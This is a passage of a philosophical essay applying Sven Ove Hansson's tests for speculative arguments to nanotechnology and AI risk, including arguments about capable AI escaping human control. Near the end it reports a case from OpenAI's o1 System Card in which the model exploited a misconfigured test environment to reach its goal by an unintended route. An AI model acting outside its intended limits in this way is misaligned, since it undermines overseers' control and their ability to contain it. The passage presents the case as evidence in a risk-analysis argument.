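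The participants wanted nanobiotechnology to focus on environmental and medical problems and to meet the needs of developing countries. Many were concerned about equality, and all seemed to think the public should be involved further. They disagreed more about how to achieve these goals, especially how strictly governments should regulate companies.

In a questionnaire, participants said that the alternative futures and the other participants' views had both influenced their advice. Godman and Hansson had designed the seminars to have this effect, and the answers give some support to Hansson's claim that imagining particular futures changes people's judgements. But people cannot always tell what influenced them, and the answers do not show that the advice was better than an ordinary discussion would have produced. In 2013, Karim Jebari and Hansson reported on further seminars, this time about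 brain-machine interfaces.

### The wider toolkit of 2016

The other work Hansson referred readers to in 2020 was his chapter *Evaluating the Uncertainties*. It appeared in *The Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis*, a 2016 book he edited with Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn, an environmental philosopher in Zurich. By then, the tools for mere possibility arguments were part of a much larger collection. The book brought together methods for setting priorities among uncertain dangers, framing a decision, choosing its time frame and selecting an option.

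This brought the method closer to Hansson's 1996 account of great uncertainty. The two tests deal mainly with unknown consequences, and people who use them assume they know the options. In *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support*, Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn explain that analysts can also use argument-based tools when the options, their framing or the relevant values are uncertain or disputed. They want analysts to state the value judgements in a decision openly, so that people can debate them.

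The book's case studies include water governance, nuclear waste, synthetic biology, financial markets and geoengineering. One geoengineering proposal is to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere. Even after a thorough investigation, people might doubt that they had identified all the dangers. The scheme would have global effects and interfere with a complex system, so it meets at least two of Hansson's criteria of seriousness. Greenhouse gas emissions also meet them and would still disturb the atmosphere if the scheme were rejected, so a decision-maker would have to compare two serious interventions in the same system.

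## How nanoethics received the paper and how its method applies to AI

Few writers on nanotechnology took up Hansson's two tests. Joachim Schummer and Davis Baird, who introduced the special issue of Techné, described his paper in two sentences. They explained that he set aside standard probabilistic risk assessment and presented a way to assess arguments about merely possible harms and benefits. The summary is accurate, but they did not comment on whether the method works.

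PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists 16 citations for the paper and 14 for *Hypothetical Retrospection*. It probably misses citations in other fields, but 16 is a modest number for a paper from 2004. Ferrari's (2010) review of the field, *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, cites more than 170 works, including two other papers from the special issue, but not Hansson's.

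According to Ferrari, the early debate was largely about whether nanoethics was a field of its own, which may be why tests for individual arguments attracted little attention. Fritz Allhoff, for example, held that nanotechnology's ethical issues do not differ in any relevant way from those of other technologies. People who use Hansson's test of alternative causes ask a similar question, but about one argument at a time. They might find that growing inequality is not specific to nanotechnology while some other effect is.

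Among other philosophers, Betz made the clearest use of the tests, in work on decision-making under deep uncertainty rather than nanoethics. Betz took from them the idea of weighing the possible outcomes of both options against each other. Hansson did most of the other development himself.

### Three other ways to judge speculative futures

Other philosophers also had to judge nanotechnology without probabilities. Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) tried to do so in *Living with Uncertainty*, which appeared in the same issue as Hansson's paper but does not cite him. They argue that a future catastrophe is a one-off event, so nobody has the experience needed to estimate its probability, and that people do not make up a figure when they lack information.

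They support the second claim with Daniel Ellsberg's example of two urns. Urn A holds ten red and ten black balls, and urn B holds twenty balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. A player chooses an urn and bets on the colour of the ball drawn. Someone who believes that 60% of the balls in B are red should choose B and bet on red, which gives a 0.6 chance of winning instead of 0.5. Someone who thinks the colours are equally common in B should have no preference between the urns. Yet when Ellsberg asked a group of leading economists, their answers supported his view that people prefer A. This is evidence that people dislike unknown odds, but it does not show that they would be wrong to follow Schwarz's recommendation and estimate them.

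Dupuy and Grinbaum also point out that predictions about society can change what happens, because people act on what they expect. They therefore propose *ongoing normative assessment*, in which people continually revise an image of the future that is credible and either attractive enough to make them bring it about or repulsive enough to make them prevent it. If the image is a catastrophe, they say, people should treat it as inevitable so that it does not happen. Their example is London's police commissioner, who said in 2004 that a terrorist attack was bound to get through and that his job was to make sure it didn't.

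Like Hansson, Dupuy and Grinbaum consider how a decision will look in hindsight, but they let the outcome affect the judgement. In their example, a man drives home drunk and skids over a pedestrian crossing. If nobody is there, he has only had a fright, but if he kills a child, people judge him much more harshly. Dupuy and Grinbaum think the same is true even of a sober driver. Hansson requires people to judge a decision by the information available at the time, so on his view the drunk driver's choice was equally wrong whether or not a child was on the crossing.

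The two methods also differ in that Dupuy and Grinbaum want people to keep the catastrophe in mind, while Hansson wants them to look for an opposite possibility. Dupuy and Grinbaum require only that the image of catastrophe be credible enough to make people act, and polywater was credible enough to make some people call for precautions. Hansson's tests, however, don't account for feedback. If a warning about insect-sized weapons led governments to ban them, the warning would have made the weapons less plausible.

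Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, prefers not to begin with the distant future. He objects to arguments that start with "if" a technology became possible and end with a consequence that seems to need attention now. He accepts, for example, that if scientists could ever end ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But he objects when people then drop the "if" and accuse anyone who doubts the research today of complicity in murder.

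Nordmann found the same pattern in extrapolations from small successes. Paralysed patients who spelled out words through a brain-computer interface could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to a workshop's draft minutes, they might communicate at nearly the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that controlling a device by concentrating was not a step towards transmitting thoughts. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported that an implant had enabled a woman to communicate at 62 words a minute, well under half the speed of ordinary conversation. The prediction was too optimistic, though less far-fetched than it may have seemed in 2007. Nordmann's distinction still holds, because the implant decoded the woman's attempts to speak and not her thoughts.

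Nordmann and Hansson agree that a mere possibility rarely justifies a demand for action, and both criticise enthusiasts and opponents alike. But Hansson asks people to think of further possibilities, whereas Nordmann is glad that ethicists "do not even need to be particularly imaginative". He considers ethical concern a scarce resource and wants it directed at existing technology, such as brain electrodes that already affect patients' movements and moods. His approach saves effort, but it could leave people unprepared. The scientists who paused genetic engineering in 1974 were acting on dangers that had not yet appeared, although the experiments had already begun.

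Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, was more willing to study speculation. Ferrari reports that he thought people exaggerated the novelty of nanotechnology's ethical issues, but still wanted philosophers to examine the visions behind the research while it was under way. He gave three reasons: visions have real consequences, people should prepare for the worst cases, and they can learn about themselves in the process. In 2010 he argued for an exploratory philosophy of nanotechnology.

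Grunwald's approach is compatible with Hansson's tests but has a different aim. Hansson wants to know whether a possibility is a reason to choose one option over another. A story about mind-reading machines might fail both tests and still help people work out why they value privacy. The two approaches conflict only if someone uses such a story to decide which research to fund.

The most far-reaching predictions of 2004 have not come true. Nobody has built a self-replicating assembler or revived a frozen person. Solar power became cheap, but mainly because manufacturers improved ordinary silicon panels and made more of them. This supports Hansson's warning against crediting a hoped-for benefit to one technology in advance. Armies now use small drones to attack and gather intelligence, though the drones are much larger than insects. Nanotechnology's clearest success is in drug delivery. Some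 COVID-19 vaccines use tiny particles of fat to carry genetic material into cells.

### Hansson's ideas in the debate on AI

Nordmann had already extended his critique to AI. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that assuming AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, seemed at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accused him of treating both outcomes as equally likely because neither was certain. But Bostrom only asked people to consider the possibility, and AI has since advanced so far that dismissing that possibility as incredible is no longer reasonable.

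Nobody appears to have published work applying Hansson's 2004 tests to AI. His own work on AI deals with more immediate questions. Hansson and Fröding (2024), in *Digital Technology in Healthcare*, discuss uses such as interpreting medical images, supporting doctors' decisions, robotic surgery and virtual psychotherapy. They emphasise the challenges of preserving human contact between patients and healthcare staff and of avoiding creating or worsening injustice. For instance, poorer patients might have to make do with a virtual psychotherapist while richer ones see a human.

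This worry resembles the "nano divide" but is more specific. Any expensive treatment can divide rich from poor, but in this case the poor would lose human contact because a cheap machine had replaced it. As the test of alternative effects would require, Hansson and Fröding also mention an opposite possibility, that AI could provide better care for everyone who needs it and that developers could program it to avoid some human biases. The outcome will depend partly on what hospitals and governments decide to pay for.

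Other work on AI cites Hansson's broader writing on the ethics of risk. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) cites his papers on when a risk is acceptable and on how to perform an ethical risk analysis. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites his 2013 book *The Ethics of Risk*.

Some researchers want to apply to AI the kind of risk analysis that Hansson thought unsuitable for future nanotechnology. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Anna Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a framework based on methods from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace the ways an AI system could cause harm, estimate the likelihood and severity of each in broad bands, and record their evidence and assumptions.

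This is more feasible for AI than it was for nanorobots, because analysts can examine and test existing systems. Giving broad bands is also more honest than giving exact figures. But an assessor who cannot tell whether a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 is still deciding under uncertainty, and readers who see only the final rating may not realise it. Hansson's warning against treating probabilities as known, as they are in a casino, therefore still applies. Looking for ways a system could fail is useful even when analysts cannot estimate how likely those failures are.

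Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, took an approach closer to Hansson's by reviewing the tacit assumptions behind claims that AI threatens humanity's existence. They note that such claims have reached the European Parliament, where a speaker echoed a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". Identifying these assumptions does not refute them, and some may be true. Avoiding the biased selection that Hansson warned about would also require examining the assumptions behind promises of AI's benefits.

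### Two arguments about more capable AI

The following example is an illustration of how the tests would work and does not come from Hansson or the other authors. It begins with a negative argument:

- More capable AI can escape human control.
- AI should not escape human control.
- Therefore, nobody should develop more capable AI.

The result of the test of alternative causes depends on who would stop. If one company abstains while its competitors continue, one of their systems could escape human control instead. If the competitors are equally advanced and no more careful, this may seem at least as plausible as an escape by the first company's system, and it would be just as bad. The argument then fails as a reason for that company to abstain.

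But this assumes that competitors would fully take the company's place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each build a system with an independent 2% chance of escaping. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one company abstains and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. If the others instead hurry to win its customers, and the chance for each of their systems rises to 2.5%, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.975⁴, which is again about 9.6%. To know whether abstaining would reduce the risk, the company would need to predict how its competitors would react, and it may have no good way to do that.

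A company whose own system escaped could not use the test as an excuse either. In hypothetical retrospection, the company could hardly defend itself to the victims by saying that a competitor might have harmed them anyway.

A worldwide halt gives a different result. If every developer stopped, no systems more capable than existing ones would be built, so none could escape. Existing systems might still escape, but this is presumably less plausible. The argument therefore passes the test if the halt works. If some developers continued in secret, perhaps with fewer precautions, the situation would again resemble one company abstaining.

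The result of the test of alternative effects also depends on who would stop developing AI. More capable AI might help people keep AI under control, for example by finding security flaws before other systems exploit them. This is a good reason to continue if competitors are going to build dangerous systems anyway. It is a much weaker reason to oppose a worldwide halt, because people would not need protection from systems that nobody had built. Supporters of AI would then have to name another benefit, such as preventing a terrible pandemic, and argue that it was at least as urgent as preventing a loss of control that might be permanent.

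The positive argument from medicine has the same structure:

- More capable AI can find cures for serious diseases.
- Someone should find these cures.
- Therefore, someone should develop more capable AI.

If one company holds back, its competitors' systems could still find the same cures, so the prospect of cures gives that company no special reason to go ahead. If a company dismisses the danger because its competitors would create it anyway, it cannot consistently justify its work by cures that they would also find.

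Under a worldwide halt, researchers could still look for cures with existing AI and ordinary laboratory work. They might be just as likely to find some of them, but later. The argument passes the test of alternative causes if there is reason to think that a particular cure requires more capable AI, or that patients would otherwise die waiting for it. Hansson made a similar demand of people who promised cheap desalination through nanotechnology.

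An opposite effect is also easy to find. AI that helps scientists develop drugs might help someone create a dangerous disease, and preventing an epidemic could be at least as urgent as finding a cure. If nobody can tell which outcome is more plausible, the possibility of cures is not a sufficient reason to develop more capable AI.

Both arguments are therefore strongest in the case of a worldwide halt. To weigh them, people would have to use the later steps of Hansson's procedure. They would probably judge the loss of control more serious, since it could be global and permanent, but they would also have to ask whether they could justify a halt to patients who died without a cure.

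### Where the comparison with nanotechnology fails

In 2004 nobody could watch a nanorobot malfunction or test one on patients. By 2026 people had observed what AI systems did, so some of the claims about AI were no longer mere possibilities.

A cybersecurity test described in the AI company OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) supports the negative argument. A version of the company's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program failed to start because of a bug. The model found a misconfiguration in the surrounding test system and used it to start a new copy of the program and get the text. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign, but noted that the model had reached its goal in an unexpected way.

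This incident shows that an AI system can act outside the limits people intended for it. It does not show how often this happens or that a system can permanently escape human control, which is a much stronger claim. But answering this evidence requires discussing what the model did and whether better safeguards would have stopped it, not just imagining a benefit.

On the positive side, the drug company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In 2025, Zuojun Xu and colleagues published results from a mid-stage (Phase 2a) trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients who took the highest daily dose all at once had gained lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo had lost some. The trial was small and short, and the drug could still fail in larger trials.

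The trial is evidence that AI can find drugs good enough to reach this stage. It is weaker support for developing more capable AI, because Insilico found rentosertib with systems that already existed, and a halt on developing more capable ones might not have prevented it.

Hansson's condition that an opposing effect must be "no less plausible" matters most in cases like these. Someone who answers the o1 incident by citing a cure that AI might find one day, or answers the trial by citing a side effect that nobody has observed, repeats the mistake of the smoker who compared cigarettes with eggs and milk. The condition does not help in the same way with systems far more capable than those of 2026, because nobody has observed such systems yet.
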